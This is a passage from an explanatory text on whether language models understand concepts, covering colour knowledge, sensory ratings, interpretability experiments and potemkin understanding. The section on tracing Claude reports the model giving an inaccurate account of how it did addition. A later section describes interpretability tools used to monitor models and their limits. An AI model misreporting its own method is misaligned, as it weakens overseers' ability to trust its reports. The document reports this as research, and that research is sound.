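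In a later study, Kim and colleagues separated facts about colours from the reasons for them. Twenty people born blind and 19 sighted people named the colours of 54 kinds of object, as Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with almost all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, including green gems that the islanders used for power. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. That person had the colour wrong but understood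 how a colour could be useful to an animal, which on a model-based account is a good part of understanding colour.

Brain imaging suggests that sighted people have two kinds of colour knowledge. Alfonso Caramazza, Yanchao Bi and colleagues found that blind people's knowledge of colour depends on a brain region usually associated with abstract words such as "justice" and "virtue". Caramazza explains the result in BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019). In 2020 Xiaoying Wang, Bi and colleagues found that one region in the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both blind and sighted people, while other regions supported it only in the sighted.

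These results count against the strictest embodied account, on which nobody could have a concept of red without having seen it. They don't show that a sighted person's concept is only an abstract code, because the regions active only in sighted people may add something to it. Some evidence also suggests that blind people use their knowledge of colour differently. In research that Kim and colleagues cite, blind people who knew that bananas are yellow were still less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar two things were.

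### Colour in models trained on text

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4, which they describe as trained only on text, to guess how many colours various objects would have. Half of the 60 objects, such as a book of fairy tales or fruit-flavoured sweets, had a reason to be colourful. The other half, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers, did not.

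Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave the fairy tales more colours than the manual. Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind people. The correlation between GPT-4's answers and those of either blind or sighted people averaged about 0.5. GPT-4's estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its own average, while both groups of people put the tape close to their own averages.

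The explanations also differed. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, and a blind participant said that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 wrote of instruction manuals, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A person could say this truthfully, but a text-only model has never seen a manual, so the sentence can't explain how it reached its answer. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a theory of why objects have the colours they do. It may not need one, because it was trained on so much text. It correctly gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, which a person could easily miss. Smaller models can go wrong by following word counts too closely. Some give "green" for bananas, because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual.

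A model's vectors can also reflect how colours relate to one another. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. From this they worked out where 18 common colour words belong in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They turned each distance, d, into a similarity score:

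similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

Two colours 10 units apart score 0.90, and two colours 50 units apart score 0.08. The researchers then took the vectors for the same words from BERT and two other text-trained models, calculated their similarity, and compared the results.

BERT's vectors matched the map with a rank correlation of up to 0.26. This means that the model and the map agree about 63 times in 100 on which of two colours is more like a third. The match is modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The models grouped similar colours together, putting violet near purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but didn't consistently get the order within a group right.

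In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a simple formula that turned word vectors into positions on the colour map. It worked much better for the real colours than for scrambled ones. Plain counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well as BERT, so even a very simple method can recover much of this structure from text. However, the researchers had to supply real colour positions to fit the formula. They therefore provided the link between the arrangement found in the text and anything visible.

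In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked how few such connections a model needs. They showed models a small grid drawn in text, with a position labelled "left", then tested whether the models could apply "right" to a similar grid. They did the same with colours, written as numerical codes. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could extend the scheme to some words for which it had no example. This supports the suggestion, also prompted by Ventris's work on Linear B, that a few links to the world may be enough to fix the meanings of many words. But grids and colour codes are still text, so GPT-3 had connected its words only with descriptions of space and colour.

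The same approach works beyond colour. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT models rate the similarity of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and musical timbres from written descriptions. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that psychologists use for musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together.

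### Ratings of 4,442 words

Most of these studies cover no more than a few dozen words. Xu and colleagues compared people and models on about 4,442 words, including concrete nouns, verbs and abstract words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants, and used 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting or how easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through a given sense, and five how much they experience it through actions with a given part of the body. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues describe the other two, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, as trained on text and images.

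People also disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no sign that the model's agreement was lower.

| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
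| Motor (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Average ratings of whether a word refers to something good or bad correlated with people's at 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Agreement was weaker on ratings about the senses and generally weakest on those about movement. When Xu and colleagues compared the whole pattern of similarities among words, the OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, but much worse on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

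The researchers suggest two reasons for the gap in movement. First, people seldom describe their movements, so text contains little about them. Recipes include instructions to knead the dough, for example, but rarely mention what the shoulders do. Second, concepts of actions may depend more on having a body. Damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words, which suggests that activity there contributes to understanding them.

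Qiu (2025) is more favourable to text and argues that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without any contact with the world. The evidence is that models' representations match people's judgements and patterns of human brain activity. The two findings are compatible if text is enough to learn how concepts are organised but leaves out much of what people feel and do. For example, a model could correctly group "hammer" with other tools but underestimate how much people use their arms when hammering.

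Xu and colleagues tested models from 2023, but more recent ones still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated with 21 models two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts. It found a large and consistent gap between models and people for abstract concepts, which Barsalou's theory also traces to bodily and emotional experience. The models could recover the relevant dimensions when asked about them directly, but when listing properties freely, they didn't draw on them as people do. The researchers also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two versions of Gemma 3. The models therefore seem to contain some of this information without using it the way people do.

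### What training on images adds

GPT-4's better scores suggest that pictures help. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the correlation with people's ratings of visual experience rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, and the correlation for how easy something is to imagine rose from 0.26 to 0.91. In the 2025 version, the improvement was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, including touch. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, and about 26% between Google's.

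There are several reasons to doubt that pictures were the main cause. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. It also matched human agreement on taste, where GPT-3.5 had fallen far short, and pictures are an unlikely source of that knowledge. Gemini, which had learned from images, didn't meet the human standard on any sensory scale, including vision, while DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Marjieh and colleagues found that training on images didn't necessarily improve GPT-4's judgements of colour. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues call their June 2023 version text-only, while Xu and colleagues, who collected their ratings in May and June 2023, count GPT-4 among the models trained on images.

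The effect of images is easier to isolate when researchers control everything the model receives. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues did this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their model learned to match frames of the video with what people were saying at the time. When given a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's surroundings, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

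This is strong evidence that a learner can connect some words with visible things from a small part of one child's experience, without 20,000 years of reading. But the words were mostly names for things the child could see, and the researchers supplied the speech as written transcripts, so the model didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound. The model also couldn't pick up a ball and drop it, so it learned to recognise a ball without the kind of experience that Barsalou thinks concepts are made of.

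Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that image models and language models are approaching the same representation of reality, because pictures and text come from the same world. They took pictures with captions and compared which pictures an image model treated as most alike with which captions a language model treated as most alike. The better the language model was at predicting text, the more the two sets of matches overlapped.

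The overlap was small, though, with a highest score of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the nearest neighbours differed between models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a real difference. They also accepted that some information exists in only one form. A caption can mention that a couple married in June, which the photograph may not show, and the photograph contains many details that nobody would write down.

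MPI CBS's *When AI "thinks" like us* (2025) describes research by German institutes and Google DeepMind on models trained to recognise images. These models often failed to capture the way people arrange concepts in levels, such as "pet dog" within "animal", and had trouble with things that are related but look different. The researchers trained one model to imitate people's judgements of similarity and used it to adjust others, which brought them much closer to human judgements. The size of this improvement suggests that seeing many pictures is not enough to produce human concepts. Some of the structure in our concepts probably comes from language and from what we do with things, rather than from how they look.

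### Knowing about scarlet

When Xu and colleagues first asked models how much they experienced things by sensing or moving, the models responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience them. This was a sensible way to get ratings, but it meant that the study measured how accurately the models rated human experience. Such scores don't show whether the rater has the experience. Blind people could give good answers about how strongly sighted people experience a sunset, and a sighted person might be bad at guessing the average answer.

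Judgements of similarity have the same limit. The psychologist Roger Shepard used a mathematical method that places similar items close together on a map. Piantadosi and colleagues note that it recovers the colour wheel using only a table of numbers for how similar people find each pair of colours. The method does this without perceiving colour, and a model could produce the right numbers without perceiving it too.

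Nor does the wheel itself determine which colour is which. Suppose that each colour has an angle, θ, on a perfect circle, and that how different two colours look depends only on the angle between them. If we turn the whole wheel by some amount, a, the angle between any two colours stays the same:

(θ₁ + a) − (θ₂ + a) = θ₁ − θ₂

If colours formed a perfectly symmetrical wheel, the wheel could be turned so that red took green's place without changing any judgement of similarity. Real colours are less symmetrical, since the brightest yellows are lighter than the brightest blues, and language adds further clues, such as that blood is red and grass is green. With enough of these clues, a model could place every colour word correctly in relation to the others. It would then contain the information that scarlet is nearer to orange than to blue, stands out against snow and strikes some people as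 aggressive.

Locke wrote about a blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. The comparison is better than Locke allowed, because both are bright and hard to ignore. A current language model could explain why the comparison works, and with a camera it could pick out a scarlet coat in a crowd. Whether anything then looks scarlet to the model is a question about consciousness, which a rating can't answer.

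## What language models represent internally

Ratings and test scores are evidence about what a model writes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal activity that produces the writing. They can record every number in that activity and change any of them, which nobody can do with a living brain. They have found patterns of activity that stand for a bridge, a board position or a planned rhyme. They have also found models that predict almost perfectly while representing the world wrongly.

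### Reading the activity, then changing it

The usual first step is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information off a model's activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents that a passage is about money. They run many passages through the model, record the vector x at one layer for each, and label each passage by hand. They then look for weights w and a constant b such that

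score = w · x + b

comes out positive for passages about money and negative for the rest. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. With invented vectors of only two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = −1 give a score of 4 for x = (3, 1) and −2 for x = (1, 3). If the same w and b also sort passages that played no part in choosing them, the activity contains the information, or something that usually goes with it. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out, texts about politicians are also about people and about politics, so a probe for one may really be reading another.

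A probe can correctly detect information in a model's activity without showing that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares unused information to a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Anthropic's team asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. They found a pattern for soccer in Claude's activity just before it answered. When they replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby, Claude named rugby. If the pattern had not affected the answer, Claude would still have said soccer.

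Probes detect only the concepts researchers think to test for. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts they didn't think of. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers call these patterns features, and label them by looking at the texts that activate them most. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude's output was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the feature affects what Claude writes, but such an extreme setting reveals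 little about how much it contributes to an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

### The Othello board

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc that was black when placed may now be white, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the current position. The model still predicted legal moves almost every time, even in games with an opening that the researchers had removed from its training data. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

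Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use the formula above, did badly. More complex probes made errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, but a complex probe may compute the position itself instead of finding it in the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. These labels suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

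Both teams also edited the board represented in the model's activity. When they changed a disc's colour or erased a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one. Li compares the model to a crow that listens to a game through a window and starts calling out legal moves. We find seeds on its perch laid out like the board, and when we rearrange them, the crow calls a move that fits the new arrangement. It is then hard to argue that the crow is only repeating sounds.

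The Othello board has only 64 squares, each with three possible states. Nanda and colleagues found that the model relied less on its internal representation of the board towards the end of a game. They suspected that simpler rules are enough once few empty squares remain. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce a world model, in the sense of a representation whose structure matches its subject. It leaves open how often this happens with subjects less tidy than a board game.

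### From memorised sums to a rule

In another experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers that return to 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock return to 1 after 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The model soon got every training sum right but failed on most new ones, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums jumped to almost 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". A researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

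Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes turning twice around a circle. For a number a, the angle is

θₐ = 2πka / 113

where k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network combines the angles for a and b with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(θₐ + θᵦ) = cos θₐ cos θᵦ − sin θₐ sin θᵦ

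together with the matching formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(θₐ + θᵦ − θ꜀), which is highest when c is correct. The wrapping takes care of itself, because 126 steps around a circle of 113 end in the same place as 13 steps.

One circle isn't precise enough. With k = 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but the neighbouring number, 14, scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k. With k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for example, the correct answer scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

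The researchers also switched off different parts of the network at various stages of training and found that the rule had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped when the network discarded those answers. Training penalised large weights, which discourages storing thousands of separate answers, and the networks generalised only when training favoured simpler solutions in this way. In effect, one network began as LOOK-UP and turned into EQUATION, which is good evidence against the claim that these systems can only memorise. But this was a tiny network trained thousands of times on one kind of sum, whereas a language model is exposed to most facts only in passing, mixed with everything else.

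### Tracing steps inside Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot in public use. They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's activity with 30 million features and drew graphs of which features influenced which. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

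The researchers gave Claude the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would think first of Texas and then of its capital, and the graph showed the same two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so the two-step reasoning was only part of what produced the answer.

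The researchers next asked Claude for a rhyming couplet. Its first line ended in "grab it" and its second was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" before the second line changed the probabilities for its last word, while the same change at any other point had no effect. This partly answers Bachmann and Nagarajan's worry that next-token training prevents planning, since Claude had learned to plan at least one line ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

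In another test, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features for smallness and for opposites were largely the same across the three languages, while separate features represented the language of the answer. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took the overlap as a hint of how far the model generalises. If a program had learned only which words occur together in each language, there would be no reason to expect it to use the same features for "small" and "petit".

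Claude's arithmetic was less like a person's. To add 36 and 59, it ran several calculations in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92, and another determined that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition by predicting answers, and nothing in that training made the two agree. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used, even when the answer is correct and the described method would also work.

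### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz, the philosophers who later proposed the word "polyphonic", distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects. Each kind builds on the one before:

| Tier | What the model connects | Examples | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge; "small" in three languages | A feature may match a human concept only roughly |
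| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Dallas, Texas and Austin; the Othello board | Shortcuts exist alongside the model of the world |
| Principled | Many facts and the rule that produces them | Sums that wrap around after 112 | The clearest case is a tiny network with one task |

In the simplest case, a model could store a fact as a single large weight linking a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for being in San Francisco. Real models spread each fact over many weights, but the idea is the same. The Othello model does more, because it has to update its facts after every move. Claude's addition belongs partly in the third tier, because it works out the last digit by a general rule but estimates the rough size of the answer by something more like a knack. Beckmann and Queloz also mention planning poems when they discuss this tier, although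 planning a rhyme is a writing skill and doesn't explain a set of facts.

Beckmann and Queloz add a distinction within the third tier. A model has "crystallized" understanding if it learned a principle during training, and "fluid" understanding if it can discover a new one while working on a problem. The network that learned to add had only crystallized understanding. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models were much weaker at the fluid kind. That judgement may be too harsh for mathematics, since Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has new problems every year.

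The tiers are useful for describing a model that has one kind of understanding of a subject but lacks another. They don't settle whether "understanding" is the right word. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could accept every finding in the table and still deny that models understand. But the findings make it much harder to claim that models contain only counts of word sequences.

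### A wrong map of Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and colleagues show how misleading good predictions can be in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models passed the usual tests for having learned the map. They chose legal turns nearly every time and could find routes between pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in training, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current position from their activity.

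Vafa and colleagues used a stricter test. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner, and the destination is the same, exactly the same onward journeys should be possible. If the routes lead to different corners, at least some of the onward journeys should differ. The models often broke both rules. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes included streets at impossible angles and flyovers above other streets.

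The errors mattered when something unexpected happened. Vafa reported that closing just 1% of the streets cut a model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a driver who knew the map would take a detour. The best results came from a model trained on random drives instead of efficient ones, probably because random drives include many more turns that a sensible driver would avoid. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on the stricter test, while one trained on championship games did badly. The Othello results therefore hold up, but they depend on the training data.

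In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues turned to planets. They trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits with a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the model some further training in predicting forces, which should be easy for a system that already relies on Newton's law. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense.

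This is a clear failure to reach the third tier, but the model's training task gave it little need to get there. Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be without mentioning force, and Kepler published them decades before Newton explained them. Beckmann and Queloz point out more generally that a model never learns a distinction that doesn't help it predict the next token. Vafa and colleagues found another example in Othello. When they trained a model on new tasks about the board, it tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. Telling such positions apart matters for planning several moves ahead but not for predicting the next one.

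### Many mechanisms and a shared workspace

Some researchers think that even in the successful cases, language models use many small tricks instead of a single model of the subject. Later work on the Othello model found rules that applied only in narrow circumstances, such as one that updated certain squares when someone played A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied. The model also tracked how far the game had progressed, and favoured moves at the edge of the board late in the game because they are more common then. Several pathways can also contribute to recalling a single fact. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to the word "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball.

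This fits Freeborn's "fractured understanding". Beckmann and Queloz call it a "motley mix" and compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. They cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter to many kinds of text from weights that matter to only a few. Removing the second group largely stopped a model from reciting passages word for word and from answering factual questions from memory. It mostly spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a passage the model was given. So models do use shortcuts, but much of what they can do doesn't depend on them.

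A model that relies on local tricks may still have a world model. Editing the Othello model's internal representation of the board changed its predicted moves in the right way, so later steps did use that representation, whatever mixture of rules kept it up to date. A person's knowledge of their own town may also be a patchwork of familiar routes. The difference matters in practice when streets are closed, because someone with a good map can find another way, while someone who knows only a collection of routes gets lost.

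*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that parts of Claude share information through a small set of activity patterns. Each pattern is linked to a word that Claude is ready to use but may never write. The Anthropic team compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. The workspace in Claude has room for only a few dozen concepts at once, and Anthropic estimates that more than nine-tenths of the model's internal activity takes place outside it.

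In one test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A pattern for "spider" appeared partway through its processing, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped that pattern for the "ant" one, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They also asked separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A single edit could not have changed all four answers correctly if Claude had stored a separate representation of France for each kind of question. This flexible reuse is much of what Evans's generality constraint requires of a concept.

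The team then removed the contents of the workspace. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is direct evidence that fluency can be separated from understanding, because fluency largely survived without understanding in a single model. It also means Claude can process the same information in two ways. When the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

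The method looks for patterns linked to single words, so it could miss a thought that no single word expresses. Anthropic also says that the results don't settle whether Claude has experiences. Still, the workspace suggests that the image of a committee whose members work alone is incomplete, at least for problems that take several steps.

### Is a world model enough?

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system with a perfect world model might still lack understanding. They define a world model as a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules for how those states change. They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether a number is prime, someone sets up that many dominoes at the start and knocks over the first. If the number has a divisor other than 1 and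 itself, a wave of falling dominoes runs down one particular branch.

With 641 dominoes at the start, that branch never falls. If asked why, a system that tracked every domino could answer that the neighbouring dominoes never fell, and say the same about those. Each answer would be correct, but none would give the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

Their second example comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who noted that a person can check every step of a proof without understanding why the steps come in that order. Their third is Niels Bohr's theory that electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps in detail and still not understand the theory, because understanding it also requires knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

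Gupta and Pruthi object to the reply that "641 is prime" can be added to the world model as another fact. If any abstract idea can count as part of a world model, they argue, the claim that understanding consists in having one explains little and becomes hard to test. This is a fair criticism of using the term loosely, but it is weaker against Beckmann and Queloz, who already treat a grasp of principles as something beyond a model of the facts. Gupta and Pruthi argue that finding a representation of a board inside a network isn't enough to show that the network understands, but they don't claim that machines are unable to understand.

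The network that learned to add contains the rule behind its sums, but it can't use the rule for anything else. It couldn't calculate what time it will be in nine hours, although that is the same kind of sum, with numbers that wrap around at a smaller value. Most people would want some flexibility of this kind before saying that the network understood arithmetic.

### How much researchers can see

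The best-known findings come from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's summary of that research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the company's developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

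The tools have their own problems. Beckmann and Queloz cite research by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly meaningful features in networks whose weights were still random. A readable label is therefore not enough, which is another reason to insist on changing the activity and checking the result. There is also no agreed theory of how a model's activity relates to human concepts, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, point out. They propose one:

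activity ≈ A × (log-probabilities of concepts) + b

where the concepts are things such as past tense or a positive tone, the probabilities are for each concept given the text so far, and A and b are fixed numbers that mix them together. If this is right, researchers could in principle undo the mixing and recover each concept. But the derivation assumes that a text almost completely reveals the concepts behind it, which is often untrue of a short or ambiguous one.

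Two leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda, who led the work on wrapped-around sums, co-wrote it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's activity into words has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models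 without writing out its reasoning.

Others are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on interpreting single neurons too soon. A famous neuron in an early image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. Cammarata instead blames ordinary design flaws and weak tools, and reports that with a better design, at least 99% of the neurons in that model's last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the case to language models, finding that their neurons can be described briefly and predicted. Even if they are right, knowing what each neuron does would not explain how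 billions of weights combine to produce an answer.

Researchers can establish that a model uses a certain representation in a certain case by editing that representation and observing the expected change in output. Failing to find a representation proves very little, because the tools miss so much. Nobody has traced the mechanism behind most of what a chatbot does, and for now the best available test is to change the problem and see whether the model can still solve it.

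## When a model can state a concept but not use it

If a pupil can explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, a teacher can expect the pupil to make a fair attempt at writing one. Exams rely on this link between a few good answers and a much wider ability. The link is weaker in language models, because a model may explain a rule correctly and then break it.

### Why exams work on people

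*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes the link between stating a concept and using it to the way people make mistakes. People misunderstand a concept in only a few common ways, and each produces consistent errors. A pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku, so one good question is enough to reveal it.

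They make this precise by treating a person's grasp of a concept as a function, f. For every string of text x that has to do with the concept, such as a possible definition or example, f(x) is 1 if the person would accept it and 0 if not. The correct function is f*, and Fₕ is the set of functions that people might actually have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions, S, for which

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

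No person can answer every question in the keystone S correctly and still misunderstand the concept. But this guarantee covers only Fₕ, the misunderstandings people have. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, and then it could answer the whole keystone correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call such an error a potemkin, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam written for people is a safe test of a model if the model can misunderstand things only in the ways people do.

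### Seven models and 32 concepts

In a test by Mancoridis and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem about winter with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and the second and fourth ended in "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft", which sounds more like "frost" than like "out". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't. They argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

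To find out how common such cases are, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, generate new examples under extra conditions, and edit examples so that they fitted or stopped fitting. One literary example had to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".

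The published failure rate for classifying is 0.55, but this is not the share of wrong answers. Guessing would get half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1:

published rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The table gives plain error rates for all three tasks.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
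|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

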